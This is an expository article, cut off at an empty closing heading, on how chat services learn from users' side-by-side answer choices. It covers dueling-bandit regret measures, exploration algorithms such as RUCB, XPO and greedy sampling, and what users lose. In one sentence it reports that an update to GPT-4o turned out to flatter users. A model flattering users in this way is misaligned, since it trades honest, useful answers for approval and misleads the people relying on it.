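# The cost of exploration when deployed chat models learn from users' pairwise choices

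## How a chat service learns when it shows a user two answers

Chat services that run on language models, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, sometimes show two answers to a question side by side, and the user picks the better one. The developer records these choices and can use large numbers of them to find out which of two models people prefer or to train the next model. Computer scientists studied this way of learning on search engines well before ChatGPT and called it the dueling bandit problem. The name comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". A gambler facing a row of them wants to find the best-paying machine but pays for every pull. In the dueling version, the gambler pulls two arms at a time and learns only which of the two did better.

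A chat service faces the same difficulty as the gambler. To find out whether an unfamiliar kind of answer is better than the usual kind, it needs someone to read it. If the reader is a paid rater, a bad answer costs a few minutes of wages. In a deployed product, the reader is a user who may act on the answer when filling out a tax form or treating a rash. How much the user loses depends on how the service chooses the two answers and on how loss is defined.

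### One round, from prompt to update

A round begins with a prompt. A language model writes its answer by drawing one word fragment after another from a probability distribution, so two runs on the same prompt usually give different answers. The service shows two answers (the displayed pair), the user picks one (the pairwise choice), and the service logs the prompt, both answers and the pick.

One pick provides very little information, so developers pool many of them to train a reward model, a second model that takes in a prompt and an answer and returns a score. They adjust the reward model until the answers users picked tend to score higher than the ones users passed over. In reinforcement learning, the chat model then writes answers to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The developers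 deploy the updated chat model, which writes the answers for later rounds.

OpenAI described a loop like this in 2022, when it introduced ChatGPT. It randomly selected model-written messages from AI trainers' conversations with the chatbot, sampled several alternatives to each, and had the trainers rank them. It then built reward models from the rankings, tuned the chat model against them with the Proximal Policy Optimization algorithm, and repeated the process several times. The comparisons came from trainers, not customers. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, professional workforces still produce the comparison data for the most popular models. But a live product constantly generates new answers to compare, and Lambert explains why fresh comparisons are attractive. Models differ in their writing habits, so developers want "on-policy" data, meaning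 comparisons of answers from the current model or a close relative.

### What OpenAI and Google disclose

In *Constraining Participation*, Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024) documented ChatGPT's feedback features over a year. In May 2023, a user who pressed the button to regenerate an answer could then mark the new one as better, worse or the same. Of the 526 users they surveyed, 62.9% had given feedback after regenerating, though the sample leaned toward early adopters and the researchers do not claim that it represents ChatGPT's users. By May 2024, the interface might also present two answers and ask the user to choose between them. In this newer format, the service decides to show a second answer without the user requesting one.

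In *Stupid Feature*, a complaint on OpenAI's community forum, a user quotes the request as "Which response do you prefer? Your choice will help make ChatGPT better". The user objected that the two answers were sometimes practically identical and at other times both wrong, with no way to say so. This is only one person's complaint, but Lambert prints a screenshot of his own in which the two answers are also very close in content, and he takes it as a sign of how noisy such data can be.

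How companies use the picks is less clear than the on-screen wording implies. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), written after an update to its GPT-4o model turned out to flatter users, lists side-by-side preferences among the metrics the company watches in A/B tests, which are trials of a candidate model on a small number of users. The post names thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal in training, but not side-by-side picks. OpenAI's help page *How your data is used to improve model performance* adds that when someone who has opted out of training gives feedback anyway, the entire conversation may be used for training. According to Lambert's summary of industry practice, whether the picks train future models or only evaluate them depends on the application.

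Google's disclosures are similar. According to its *Feedback* policy for AI Studio, a tool for developers, users "might occasionally see" two responses to a prompt and be asked to vote. Google records the prompt, all the options shown, the vote, which model generated the response and the parameter settings. It uses feedback to improve its products and machine-learning technologies. *Send feedback or report a problem with Gemini Apps*, which covers Google's consumer product, gives the same broad purpose and adds that trained staff review what users send.

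None of these documents explains how the company picks the second answer. It could be another sample from the same model, the same model's answer under different settings, a rival model's answer, or one chosen by an algorithm that looks for informative comparisons. Lambert writes that his two answers came from different ChatGPT beta models. Google logs the model and parameters, which would be useful for comparing models this way but doesn't prove that it does so. There is no basis for assuming that either company deliberately serves a worse answer, and OpenAI writes that it starts an A/B test once it believes the candidate may be an improvement.

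"Worse" can mean at least three things, and an answer can be worse in one sense but not another. It can be worse on average, meaning that most people who might send the prompt would prefer the other answer. It can be worse for this user, who may want all the arithmetic behind a mortgage when most people want a short explanation. Or it can be unsafe, meaning that following it does harm whatever the reader thinks of it. A user may happily pick an unsafe answer, in which case the service records the choice as a success.

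### Utility, and what a choice reveals about it

The theory compresses "how good this answer is to this user" into a number, its utility. Nobody observes utilities. The usual bridge from utilities to choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that the chance of one answer beating another is a logistic function of the difference in their utilities:

$$P(\text{A beats B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(u_A - u_B)}}$$

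When two answers have equal utility, the user picks each half the time. The user picks the better answer 62% of the time when the utility gap is 0.5, 73% when it is 1, and 88% when it is 2. These probabilities give utility a definite unit.

Adding ten points to the utility of both answers changes none of these chances, so the service can learn only differences between utilities from users' choices. This is the formal version of the forum user's complaint. A choice between two wrong answers looks the same as a choice between two excellent ones. Lambert notes that in preference data generally, the chosen answer is better than the alternative shown, but all the answers shown may be incorrect.

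A classical dueling bandit has a fixed list of options and can compare each pair many times. A chat service seldom gets the same prompt twice, so it has to apply what it learns from one pair of answers to other pairs. *Dueling Bandits with Dependent Arms* (Chen and Frazier, 2017) formalized a way to do this. Each option has observable features, and its utility is a known function of those features and an unknown vector of preferences. Comparing two options therefore also gives information about options the user has never seen. For text, a reward model generalizes from compared answers to new ones.

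Because the reward model is only an estimate, a chat model that chases its scores too hard can end up writing answers that score well and read badly. Developers therefore add KL regularization, a penalty that keeps the updated model's answer probabilities close to those of a reference model, often the model from before the update. Training then maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

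where $r(x,y)$ is the reward model's score for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, $\pi$ is the new model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference, and the KL term (for Kullback–Leibler divergence) is the average, over the new model's answers, of the logarithm of how much more probable it makes each one than the reference does. The ideal solution multiplies each answer's reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales so that the total is one. If one answer scores higher than another by $\beta$, its odds against that other answer rise by a factor of about 2.7. A large $\beta$ thus means small changes, and at any $\beta$ an answer that the reference model could give keeps some probability, though perhaps a minute one.

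### Two ways to fill the second slot

In ordinary sampling, the service draws both answers from the current model at its usual randomness, with no bonus for uncertainty. Theory papers call this greedy or passive. In planned exploration, the service chooses which answers to show based partly on their expected quality and partly on what it can learn from the user's choice.

Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences*, a set of course slides, describes how planned exploration would work in a chat product. The service generates several candidate answers to the prompt and uses past choices to maintain a probability distribution over their utilities. It then draws utilities from that distribution and shows the answers with the highest drawn utilities, a method known as Thompson sampling. Suppose the service estimates one candidate's utility at 0.8, give or take 0.1, and another's at 0.5,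 give or take 0.6, because users have compared few answers like the second. If those margins are standard deviations of bell curves, the second candidate comes out ahead in about 31% of draws. A rule that always took the highest estimate would never choose it, while ordinary sampling would show it as often as the model generates it, regardless of how much is known about its quality.

The second candidate is weaker only by the service's current estimate, and its true utility may be 1.2. The service uses its estimates to choose which pairs to show, but the user's loss depends on the true utilities.

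### Three measures of what the user loses

Let $u^*$ be the utility of the best available answer and $u_1$, $u_2$ the utilities of the two on display. Three quantities, each added up over rounds, compete as measures of the cost:

- Strong regret: $u^* - \frac{u_1 + u_2}{2}$
- Weak regret: $u^* - \max(u_1, u_2)$
- Chosen-answer loss: $u^* - u_{\text{chosen}}$

Yue, Broder and colleagues introduced strong and weak regret in *The K-armed Dueling Bandits Problem*, published at a conference in 2009 and in a journal in 2012. Their example was a search engine newly installed on a company's intranet, which has to learn from employees' clicks which of its built-in ranking functions suits the company's documents. For each of the two options shown, they measured how far the probability that the best option would beat it exceeds one half. Strong regret was the sum of these two gaps, and weak regret was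 the smaller one. No gap can exceed 0.5, so a terrible answer counts for little more than a poor one.

*Dueling Bandits with Weak Regret* (Chen and Frazier, 2017) restates both measures in terms of utilities and defines strong regret as the average of the two gaps, which gives the formulas above. The Stanford slides define it as the larger gap. Anyone comparing figures across papers has to check which definition each one uses, since the same pair's strong regret can differ by a factor of two.

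Chen and Frazier also explain when each measure fits. Weak regret suits a food-delivery app that recommends two restaurants, because it is zero whenever one of them is the diner's favorite. Strong regret suits a search engine that interleaves results from two rankings into one list, because a bad ranking spoils the list even when the other is perfect. Hilgendorf (2018), in *Duelling Bandits with Weak Regret in Adversarial Environments*, says more generally that weak regret suits cases where the inferior option does no significant damage to the pair. Chat falls between the two examples. The user gets two separate answers, as the diner gets two separate restaurants, but the diner knows what she likes, while people often ask a chatbot a question because they cannot judge the answer.

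Whether total regret keeps growing depends on how it is measured. Chen and Frazier's algorithm, Winner Stays, tallies wins minus losses for each option and shows the leader in one slot and challengers in the other. Its expected weak regret stays below a fixed constant however long it runs. Expected strong regret must, in the worst case, grow with the logarithm of the number of rounds under any algorithm, a result they credit to Yue and colleagues. *Tree-Guided Identify-Then-Exploit* (2026) explains that under weak regret, one slot can exploit the current leader while the other explores. Under strong regret, the only pair that adds no regret is the best answer shown twice, which gives the algorithm no new information.

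A constant bound can still be large. In a simulation with 50 options, where the better one won 80% of the time, Winner Stays found the best after about 500 comparisons. For the same numbers, Chen and Frazier's bound allows up to roughly 5,500 rounds in which the best option isn't shown. If the better option wins only 55% of the time, that limit rises to about 80 million. The bound is loose, as the simulation shows, but Lambert and the forum user both reported seeing close contests.

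### Answers A, B and C

Take a prompt with three possible answers: A with utility 1.0, B with 0.5 and C with −1.0. The best available utility is 1.0.

| Displayed pair | Strong regret | Weak regret | Chance that the user picks the weaker answer | Expected chosen-answer loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.25 | 0 | 38% | 0.19 |
| A and C | 1.0 | 0 | 12% | 0.24 |
| B and C | 1.25 | 0.5 | 18% | 0.77 |

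If the service shows A and C, the user picks C with probability $1/(1+e^2)$, or 0.12, under the Bradley–Terry model and loses 2 points by doing so, so the expected loss is 0.24. If it shows B and C, the user picks B with probability 0.82 and loses 0.5 points, or picks C with probability 0.18 and loses 2, so the expected loss is 0.77.

Swapping B for C beside the best answer quadruples strong regret, leaves weak regret at zero and raises the expected chosen-answer loss only from 0.19 to 0.24. A worse companion is costlier to pick but easier to reject. When the best answer is in the pair and the other trails it by a gap $g$, the expected loss is

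$$\frac{g}{1 + e^{g}}$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $e^g(g-1) = 1$, which holds near $g = 1.28$. Substituting this condition into the expected loss gives a maximum of $g - 1$, or about 0.28, however bad the companion is. At a gap of 4, the expected loss has fallen to 0.07, while strong regret has risen to 2.

When the best answer is missing from the pair, expected chosen-answer loss is weak regret plus the same expression, with $g$ now the gap between the two displayed answers. Expected chosen-answer loss therefore lies between weak regret and weak regret plus 0.28. Under these assumptions, large losses come from leaving out the good answer, as the pair of B and C does.

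All three measures compare what the user receives with the best available answer, which is not necessarily what the user would have received otherwise. Suppose the service would have shown B alone, a loss of 0.5. Showing B beside A reduces the expected loss to 0.19, so the user is better off. Showing B beside C raises it from 0.5 to 0.77, so exploring adds a loss of 0.27. An experiment that reports only regret can make exploration look harmful even when the ordinary service was no better.

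The ceiling of 0.28 depends on three assumptions about the user, each of which can fail. The first is that the user reads both answers. A user who reads only one, placed at random, and acts on it incurs the full strong regret on average, which for A and C is 1.0 rather than 0.24. The second is that the user chooses by true utility, with errors that become rarer as the gap widens. If C is a confident falsehood that the user picks 70% of the time, the expected loss is 1.4, which exceeds even the strong regret. The third is that the user relies on the chosen answer and does not, for example, remember a dosage from the rejected one. The formulas also omit the time spent reading a second answer.

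### Four views on what to show

People who share these definitions still disagree about which answers a service should show its users. Advocates of planned exploration hold that ordinary sampling may take far too long to produce the answers most useful for learning, so the service should choose some pairs for their information even when one answer looks worse. Defenders of ordinary sampling hold that the model's own randomness, KL regularization and the variety of users' prompts already supply enough informative comparisons, and that deliberate exploration makes users somewhat worse off for little gain. Others would allow exploration only if users as a group never do worse, by more than a stated amount, than they would have with a baseline model, the trusted model already in service. A fourth group would explore only with paid raters, simulations and logged data, never with live users, because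 they doubt that showing a better answer on the same screen reliably protects the person reading the worse one.

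## The case for planned exploration

Without planned exploration, a service that always shows its current favorite can get stuck on a worse answer. In the earlier example, A and B have utilities of 1.0 and 0.5. If the service shows them side by side to three users and from then on serves whichever answer won more often, there is a 32% chance that B wins at least two of the three picks. Every later user then gets B and loses 0.5 points, and the service can't correct the mistake because nobody sees A again. Showing B in both slots doesn't help, since a choice between identical answers is a coin flip regardless of their quality.

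A longer trial makes this mistake less likely, but even with 63 users instead of three, B still wins about 2% of the time. A service that then permanently adopts the winner loses, on average, about 0.01 points on every future prompt, so its total loss grows in proportion to the number of prompts. Theorists call this linear regret, and dueling-bandit algorithms are designed to avoid it.

### Giving losers another chance

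One way out is to treat every answer as possibly better than its record. Zoghi, Whiteson and colleagues (2013), in *Relative Upper Confidence Bound for the K-Armed Dueling Bandit Problem*, turned this idea into an algorithm known as RUCB. The service keeps a tally $w_{ij}$ of how often answer $i$ has beaten answer $j$. Each round $t$ then goes as follows:

1. For every pair, the service computes an optimistic win rate, which is the observed share of wins plus a bonus that shrinks as comparisons of that pair accumulate:

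$$u_{ij} = \frac{w_{ij}}{w_{ij}+w_{ji}} + \sqrt{\frac{\alpha \ln t}{w_{ij}+w_{ji}}}$$

2. It picks a champion at random from the answers whose optimistic rate is at least one half against every other answer.
3. It picks as challenger the answer with the highest optimistic rate against the champion. The champion's rate against itself is fixed at one half, so it fills both slots only when no rival's rate is higher.
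4. It shows the two, records the user's pick and updates the tally.

The setting $\alpha$ must exceed one half. Suppose it is 0.51, and C has won 2 of its 20 comparisons with A. At round 100 the bonus is 0.34, so C's optimistic rate against A is 0.44. This is below one half, so C isn't shown while A is champion. But the bonus grows with $\ln t$ even when the pair isn't being compared, and around round 530 the rate passes one half and C can appear beside A again. If C loses that comparison, it is excluded until about round 850, and after another loss until about round 1,370. An answer that lost early by bad luck therefore always gets another chance, while a truly bad one is compared less and less often. In the long run the service mostly shows A beside A, so a chat user effectively sees one answer.

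Zoghi and colleagues proved that RUCB's strong regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, as long as one answer beats each of the others more than half the time. The other answers need not form a consistent ranking.

Double Thompson Sampling, which Wu and Liu published in 2016, uses random draws instead of RUCB's bonus. For each pair, the service keeps a probability distribution over the true win rate (a Beta distribution, whose two parameters are each answer's wins plus one). It draws a win rate for every pair, and the answer that beats the most others in that draw goes in the first slot. It then draws fresh win rates for the answers against this first one, again fixing the first answer's rate against itself at one half, and puts the answer with the highest rate in the second slot. At both steps, the service narrows the candidates using confidence bounds like RUCB's. Without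 the second draw, an answer that beat all its rivals in the first draw would always be paired with itself.

If A has won only one of three comparisons with B, a random draw puts A ahead 31% of the time, so further comparisons would soon correct the unlucky start in the opening example. C has won 2 of its 20 comparisons with A, so a draw puts it ahead of A only about once in 9,000 times.

### The price under strong and weak regret

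These algorithms keep paying for comparisons, and under strong regret there is no way to avoid it. Komiyama, Honda and colleagues (2015), in *Regret Lower Bound and Optimal Algorithm in Dueling Bandit Problem*, considered every algorithm whose regret grows more slowly than any power of the number of rounds $T$, whatever the true win rates happen to be. To rule out a losing answer by comparing it with one that beats it at rate $p$, any such algorithm eventually needs about

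$$\frac{\log T}{d(p, 1/2)}, \qquad d(p,1/2) = p \log 2p + (1-p)\log 2(1-p)$$

comparisons. The quantity $d$ measures how strongly an average pick counts against the possibility that the two answers are tied. For close contests it is roughly $2\Delta^2$, where $\Delta$ is the distance of the win rate from one half. Komiyama and colleagues measure regret in these win-rate gaps, so each display of the best answer beside a rival costs $\Delta/2$. Multiplying the two gives about $\log T / 4\Delta$ for each rival, and the total is the sum over all rivals. It grows with the number of options and with $\log T$ divided by the gap. Their own algorithm attains the bound, so it can't be tightened.

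The logarithm arises because a mistaken dismissal is permanent. It causes some loss on every remaining prompt, so with $T$ prompts ahead the service can tolerate an error probability of only about $1/T$. Each comparison cuts that probability by a roughly constant factor, so reaching $1/T$ takes about $\log T$ comparisons.

For A and B, the formula gives roughly 460 comparisons in the first million rounds and 680 in the first billion. The formula is asymptotic, so these figures are only a guide. They still lend some support to planned exploration at large scale, because the chance that a given user receives the test falls from about 1 in 2,200 to about 1 in 1.5 million.

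Comparing a weak answer with the best one is usually the way to rule it out with the least regret (the loss from showing users worse answers), and under the Bradley–Terry model it always is. Komiyama and colleagues constructed an exception in which the best answer beats three others 60% of the time, while those three beat one another in a circle 90% of the time. Comparing the three with each other then adds about a ninth as much regret as comparing each with the best, even though users never see the best answer in those comparisons. Such a circle can't arise if each answer has a single utility, but it can arise in a mixed population of users.

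Weak regret behaves differently because showing a challenger adds none when the best answer is beside it. In Chen and Frazier's Winner Stays, the incumbent faces each challenger in turn, and one pass through all of them makes a round. Each round the incumbent survives raises its tally and lowers its challengers' tallies, so unseating it takes a longer run of lucky wins. If the better answer wins 62% of the time in the closest contest, there is less than a 0.5% chance that a worse answer holds the incumbent's slot against a better one at any point after the tenth round. This probability shrinks geometrically with each round, so its sum over infinitely many rounds is finite. The service can therefore keep testing challengers forever while total weak regret stays under a fixed limit.

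If the win rate in the closest contest, $p$, is 51%, however, the same bound is 64% rather than 0.5%. Chen and Frazier's general limit on weak regret grows with the square of the number of options and the inverse cube of $2p-1$. Their limit for answers with a consistent ranking grows more slowly with the number of options, but with the inverse sixth power of $2p-1$. *Tree-Guided Identify-Then-Exploit* reduces the dependence on $2p-1$ to roughly the inverse square, times a logarithm. Its algorithm picks an initial incumbent through knockout tournaments, then tests every challenger against it in repeated passes, allowing a smaller chance of error on each successive pass. It runs a tournament to replace the incumbent only if a challenger appears to beat it.

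### How many comparisons separate two answers

A textbook calculation shows which comparisons are expensive. After $n$ picks, the observed win rate has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. To name the winner at 95% confidence, the service needs the observed rate to be at least 1.96 standard errors from one half. Setting $p - 0.5$ equal to that distance and solving for $n$ gives

$$n \approx \frac{3.84\,p(1-p)}{(p-0.5)^2}$$

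Under the Bradley–Terry model, a win rate of $p$ corresponds to a utility gap of $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. When one of the two answers is the best available, showing the pair once adds half of this gap to strong regret.

| Win rate of the better answer | Utility gap | Comparisons needed | Strong regret per display | Total strong regret | Total expected chosen-answer loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.88 | 1.99 | 3 | 1.00 | 3 | 0.7 |
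| 0.62 | 0.49 | 63 | 0.24 | 15 | 12 |
| 0.55 | 0.20 | 380 | 0.10 | 38 | 34 |
| 0.51 | 0.04 | 9,600 | 0.02 | 192 | 188 |

Near ties have the highest total cost but the lowest cost per display. Halving a small gap quadruples the number of comparisons and doubles the total cost. Weak regret is zero in every row.

The comparison counts are too low. Three picks can't establish a preference at 95% confidence, since even a perfect record needs six. The counts in the other rows give only about a 50% chance of reaching that confidence, and raising the chance to 80% takes about twice as many comparisons. A service that checks the tally after every pick also needs a stricter test, because each check is another chance of a false positive. With the stopping rule in *Tree-Guided Identify-Then-Exploit*, separating answers at a win rate of 0.62 takes about 570 comparisons instead of 63.

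None of these corrections changes the pattern, which weakens the common objection that planned exploration means feeding users bad answers. A sensible algorithm can identify a clearly bad answer within a few displays, and it mostly stops showing that answer afterward. Most of the testing compares answers so close in quality that most users would hardly notice a difference. Such close comparisons occur in real systems. In a set of win rates for six ranking functions on arXiv's search engine, which Komiyama and colleagues used as an example, the best function beat the others only 54% to 61% of the time.

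The total of 192 for the closest pair is also less serious than it looks. A service that doesn't know which answer is better and shows one at random loses the same 0.02 points per prompt, without learning which to keep. If a difference of 0.04 points is too small to matter, the service can stop testing and keep either answer.

But the table describes only one pair, and a language model can write a practically endless number of bad answers. Showing each of them a few times would add up to a great deal of harm. Average utility is also a poor measure of the harm from an answer that injures someone the first time it is shown. The theory is therefore reassuring only if the service can recognize most bad answers without showing them, by generalizing from the answers users have already compared.

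### Exploration with a reward model

Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes (2026), in *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits*, replace the tallies with a learned reward function. Their algorithm, GINOP, considers both slots together and picks the pair that maximizes

$$\hat f(x) + \hat f(x') + \omega(x,x')$$

where $\hat f$ is the estimated reward and $\omega$ is the width of the range of reward differences between the two answers that past choices leave plausible. An answer paired with itself has no such uncertainty, so its bonus is zero. It follows that the service prefers A beside B to A shown twice only when the uncertainty about their difference exceeds the estimated gap. If the estimates for A, B and C are 1.0, 0.5 and −1.0, B needs an uncertainty above 0.5 and C needs one above 2. A large estimated gap keeps C off the screen unless the service has very little idea how C compares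 with A.

For a language model, the service can't list every possible answer and search for the best pair. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) proposes XPO, which builds exploration into training instead. XPO starts from Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains the chat model on users' choices without a separate reward model. DPO makes the chosen answers more probable, relative to the reference model, than the rejected ones. In online DPO, the current model generates both answers by ordinary sampling, someone picks one, and the developer retrains on all the choices so far.

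Xie and colleagues prove that learning without planned exploration can fail even when there are only two possible answers, if the reference model almost never writes the better one. Suppose it does so once in 100,000 tries, the better answer's reward is higher by 1, and the KL penalty $\beta$ is 0.05. The ideal model multiplies that answer's odds by $e^{20}$, or about 485 million, and so gives it nearly always. But a service that draws two answers per round from the reference model needs an average of 50,000 rounds to produce it once, and users can't choose it before then.

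They prove that for small $\beta$ there is a reference model with which online DPO has a fixed chance of staying at least 1/8 below the optimum for the first $\frac{1}{2}e^{1/(8\beta)}$ rounds. That is about 260 rounds at $\beta = 0.02$ and about 134,000 at 0.01. InstructGPT, an OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT, reportedly worked best with $\beta$ between 0.01 and 0.02, but the comparison is loose because the effect of a given $\beta$ depends on the scale of the rewards.

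In XPO, the current model writes only the first answer, and the reference model writes the second. XPO also adds a novelty bonus to DPO's training objective by penalizing the probability that the new model gives to the second answers collected so far. Those answers are what the reference model typically writes, so the penalty pushes the new model toward answers that users haven't yet compared. As with RUCB's bonus, trying unfamiliar answers either gives users something better or leads to choices that correct the model's overestimate of those answers.

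XPO's guarantee depends on whether some single distribution could cover the answers that all the candidate models might give, rather than on how often the reference model writes the best answer. This condition is often much milder. The guarantee is still far from practical, because its error bound contains the factor $e^{2R}$, where $R$ is the range of possible rewards. When $R$ is 5, the factor is about 22,000, and the number of rounds needed rises with the square of the factor.

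The experiment in the paper is small. Xie and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model in three iterations, with another model making the choices in place of people. XPO finished ahead of the same procedure without the bonus on two chat benchmarks, by 29.4 to 27.3 and by 27.2 to 24.9. They caution that repeating a run with a different random seed can shift win rates by three or four points, which is more than either difference. (How many choices exploration saves is a separate question, which later experiments address more directly.)

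How widely the argument applies depends on how rare the best answers are. Xie and colleagues have in mind tasks such as original proofs, which are much easier to check than to write and which a model is unlikely to produce by chance. For a question about a tax form, a well-trained model may already give the best available answer in one try out of five, so ordinary sampling would find it without planned exploration. The proof shows that ordinary sampling can fail, but it does not show that this happens with the prompts people typically send.

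### When the bonus picks the wrong comparisons

Planned exploration can also fail. Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, examined XPO and two similar methods and found that the bonuses these methods use can lead them to choose the wrong answers to compare.

Their first example concerns VPO, an algorithm by Cen and colleagues in which the current model writes both answers. One of the three possible answers has reward 1 and the other two have reward 0, and the reference model writes each equally often. VPO's bonus favors answers whose rewards are uncertain relative to a fixed benchmark. Suppose the benchmark is the good answer and neither of the first two draws includes it. The bonus then favors the two bad answers, because nobody has compared them with the good one. The updated model therefore writes the bad answers almost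 exclusively, and users compare them with each other, which gives no information about how either compares with the good one.

Li and Yan prove that, with probability at least 16%, VPO stays half a point or more below the optimum in every round after the first, up to round $\frac{1}{2}e^{R/\beta}$. With $R = 1$ and $\beta = 0.05$, regret can therefore grow linearly for about 240 million rounds. A pair drawn from the original reference model would include the good answer five times out of nine.

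XPO avoids this problem by taking its second answer from the reference model, but Li and Yan's other example shows a weakness in that rule. In this example, the reference model nearly always writes a poor answer with reward 0. Two rare answers are much better, with rewards of $R$ and $R-2$. Users almost always pick either rare answer over the poor one, so their choices don't show which rare answer is better. If users compared the two rare answers directly, they would pick the better one 88% of the time, and a handful of comparisons would be enough to identify it.

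This second result is weaker than the first because it guarantees a loss of only 0.01 per round, with a probability of at least 1/64. If $R$ is 10 and the reference model writes each rare answer once in 10,000 tries, the loss persists for 10,000 rounds. The result is consistent with XPO's guarantee, which already allows the number of rounds to grow exponentially with the range of rewards. It shows that some exponential growth is unavoidable with this kind of sampling.

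Li and Yan's remedy is to update the benchmark each round. The previous round's model writes one answer, the current model writes the other, and the bonus rewards uncertainty relative to the previous model. As both models improve, users see fewer one-sided pairs and more strong answers whose order is still in doubt. Feng and Fu (2025), in *Thompson Sampling in Online RLHF with General Function Approximation*, reached a similar design using random draws. They report that pairing answers from newer and older models balances learning against performance, and prove that regret grows with $\sqrt{T}$.

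Under Li and Yan's scheme, regret no longer depends exponentially on the number of answers or the range of rewards. In exchange, it grows slightly faster with $T$, as $T^{(\beta+1)/(\beta+2)}$, which is close to $\sqrt{T}$ when $\beta$ is small. They prove this bound only for a fixed list of answers with no prompts, and they assume that the reference model is at most a set factor more likely to give a bad answer than a clearly better one. Whether the bound holds for a chat service, where nearly every prompt is new, remains open.

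The two sampling rules also affect users differently. Under XPO, one of the two answers always comes from the familiar reference model, which may suit a cautious service. But if that model is worse than the best model by a fixed amount, its answers add strong regret at a constant rate for as long as the service keeps collecting choices. Under Li and Yan's rule, both answers improve as learning proceeds, but in the early rounds both may come from models that the bonus has pushed toward untested answers, so the user may have no familiar answer to choose.

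## The case that ordinary sampling explores enough

A service that always shows the answer it currently rates highest can get stuck on an inferior one. But chat models trained with KL regularization sample their answers at random, and the KL penalty keeps an answer's probability from collapsing after a few bad results. Defenders of ordinary sampling conclude that a service never has to pick an answer just to learn how good it is.

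### How the penalty keeps every answer in play

Papers on this question write $\eta$ for $1/\beta$, so a larger $\eta$ means a weaker penalty. If the reward model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$ a score of $R(x,y)$, the ideal model described earlier writes each answer with probability

$$\pi(y|x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\, e^{\eta R(x,y)}}{\sum_{y'} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y'|x)\, e^{\eta R(x,y')}}$$

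Suppose all scores lie between 0 and 1. The multiplier $e^{\eta R}$ then lies between 1 and $e^\eta$, and so does the denominator, which is an average of these multipliers. Training can therefore raise or lower an answer's probability by a factor of at most $e^\eta$, however wrong the reward model is. At $\eta = 1$, this limit is about 2.7.

Answers A, B and C in the earlier example have utilities of 1.0, 0.5 and −1.0. Suppose the reference model writes them 20%, 50% and 30% of the time, and a run of unlucky picks leads the reward model to score A at −1.0 while scoring B and C correctly. At $\eta = 1$, the updated model still writes A 7% of the time, so A appears in about one in seven displayed pairs. When A is paired with B, users tend to pick A, and the reward model's score for A recovers.

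### Logarithmic regret without a bonus

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, turned this intuition into a theorem. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) Each round of their algorithm goes as follows:

1. The current model writes one answer and the reference model writes the other.
2. The user picks one.
3. The service finds the reward function that makes all the picks so far most likely.
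4. It puts that function into the reweighting formula, without any bonus for uncertainty, to get the next model.

They measure regularized regret. A model's regularized value is its average reward minus the KL penalty, and its regret is the shortfall from the highest value any model could reach. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the total over $T$ rounds is at most a constant times

$$e^{\eta}\, d\, \log(NT/\delta)$$

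Here $N$ is the number of candidate reward functions and $d$ is their eluder dimension, which measures how often a learner that has fitted all earlier comparisons can still mispredict a new one. The total grows with $\log T$, as it does for the best methods that use bonuses.

The proof begins by showing that small errors in the reward model do little harm. The reweighted model maximizes the regularized value, so a small error lowers that value roughly in proportion to the error's square. In the example, at $\eta = 1$, overrating B by 0.1 lowers the regularized value by 0.0012, and doubling the error quadruples the loss to 0.0048. The proof then uses the bounded factor. Every candidate model writes each answer as often as the reference model does, to within a factor of $e^\eta$, so a reward function that is accurate on the reference model's answers is also accurate on the answers any later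 model will write. Squared errors shrink roughly as $1/t$, so the total loss over $T$ rounds grows as $\log T$. Without the penalty, the loss is proportional to the error itself, which shrinks only as $1/\sqrt{t}$, so the total grows as $\sqrt{T}$.

The theorem assumes that prompts come from a fixed distribution, that one of the candidate reward functions is exactly right (realizability), and that rewards lie between 0 and 1. The last assumption limits how strong users' preferences can be, because the Bradley–Terry model fixes the unit of reward. With a range of 1, the best answer beats the worst only 73% of the time. If users pick a correct sum over a wrong one 99% of the time, the range must be at least 4.6, and the limit on how far probabilities can move rises from $e^\eta$ to $e^{4.6\eta}$. A second theorem does not assume utilities and covers users with cyclic preferences, with the same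 growth in $T$.

Wu and colleagues also ran simulations with six possible answers and $\eta = 1$. Ordinary sampling's regret grew at nearly the same rate as that of methods with bonuses, but its total was slightly higher. They attribute the difference to a somewhat worse constant and leave open whether the factor $e^\eta$ is necessary.

Later work has changed the constants without removing this difficulty. Wang, Hong and Wang (2026), in *When Greedy Sampling Explores*, eliminated the eluder dimension, which can be very large for flexible reward functions. When users rate single answers, their bound is proportional to

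$$\eta\, e^{2\eta} \log T \,\log(NT/\delta)$$

and they extend the approach to pairwise choices. The factor $e^{2\eta}$ is about 7 at $\eta = 1$, 400 at $\eta = 3$ and 485 million at $\eta = 10$. Wang and colleagues conclude that ordinary sampling has the sharper guarantee when the penalty is strong and that bonuses have the sharper one when it is weak. Both guarantees are upper limits, so the comparison doesn't establish which method would learn faster in a particular product.

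Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026) removed the exponential factor in *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences*. When they applied the earlier analysis by Wu's group to their own preference model, they got a factor of $e^{9\eta}$, or about 500 billion at $\eta = 3$. They also showed that the slow growth doesn't depend on the KL penalty, since small errors also do little harm under any strongly convex penalty (one that curves upward at least as fast as some parabola). But their algorithm fills the second slot from a separate policy, whose answers must vary in every feature the preference model uses. Although the algorithm doesn't use uncertainty to choose answers, someone still has to design the second slot for variety.

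### Learning which answer is best

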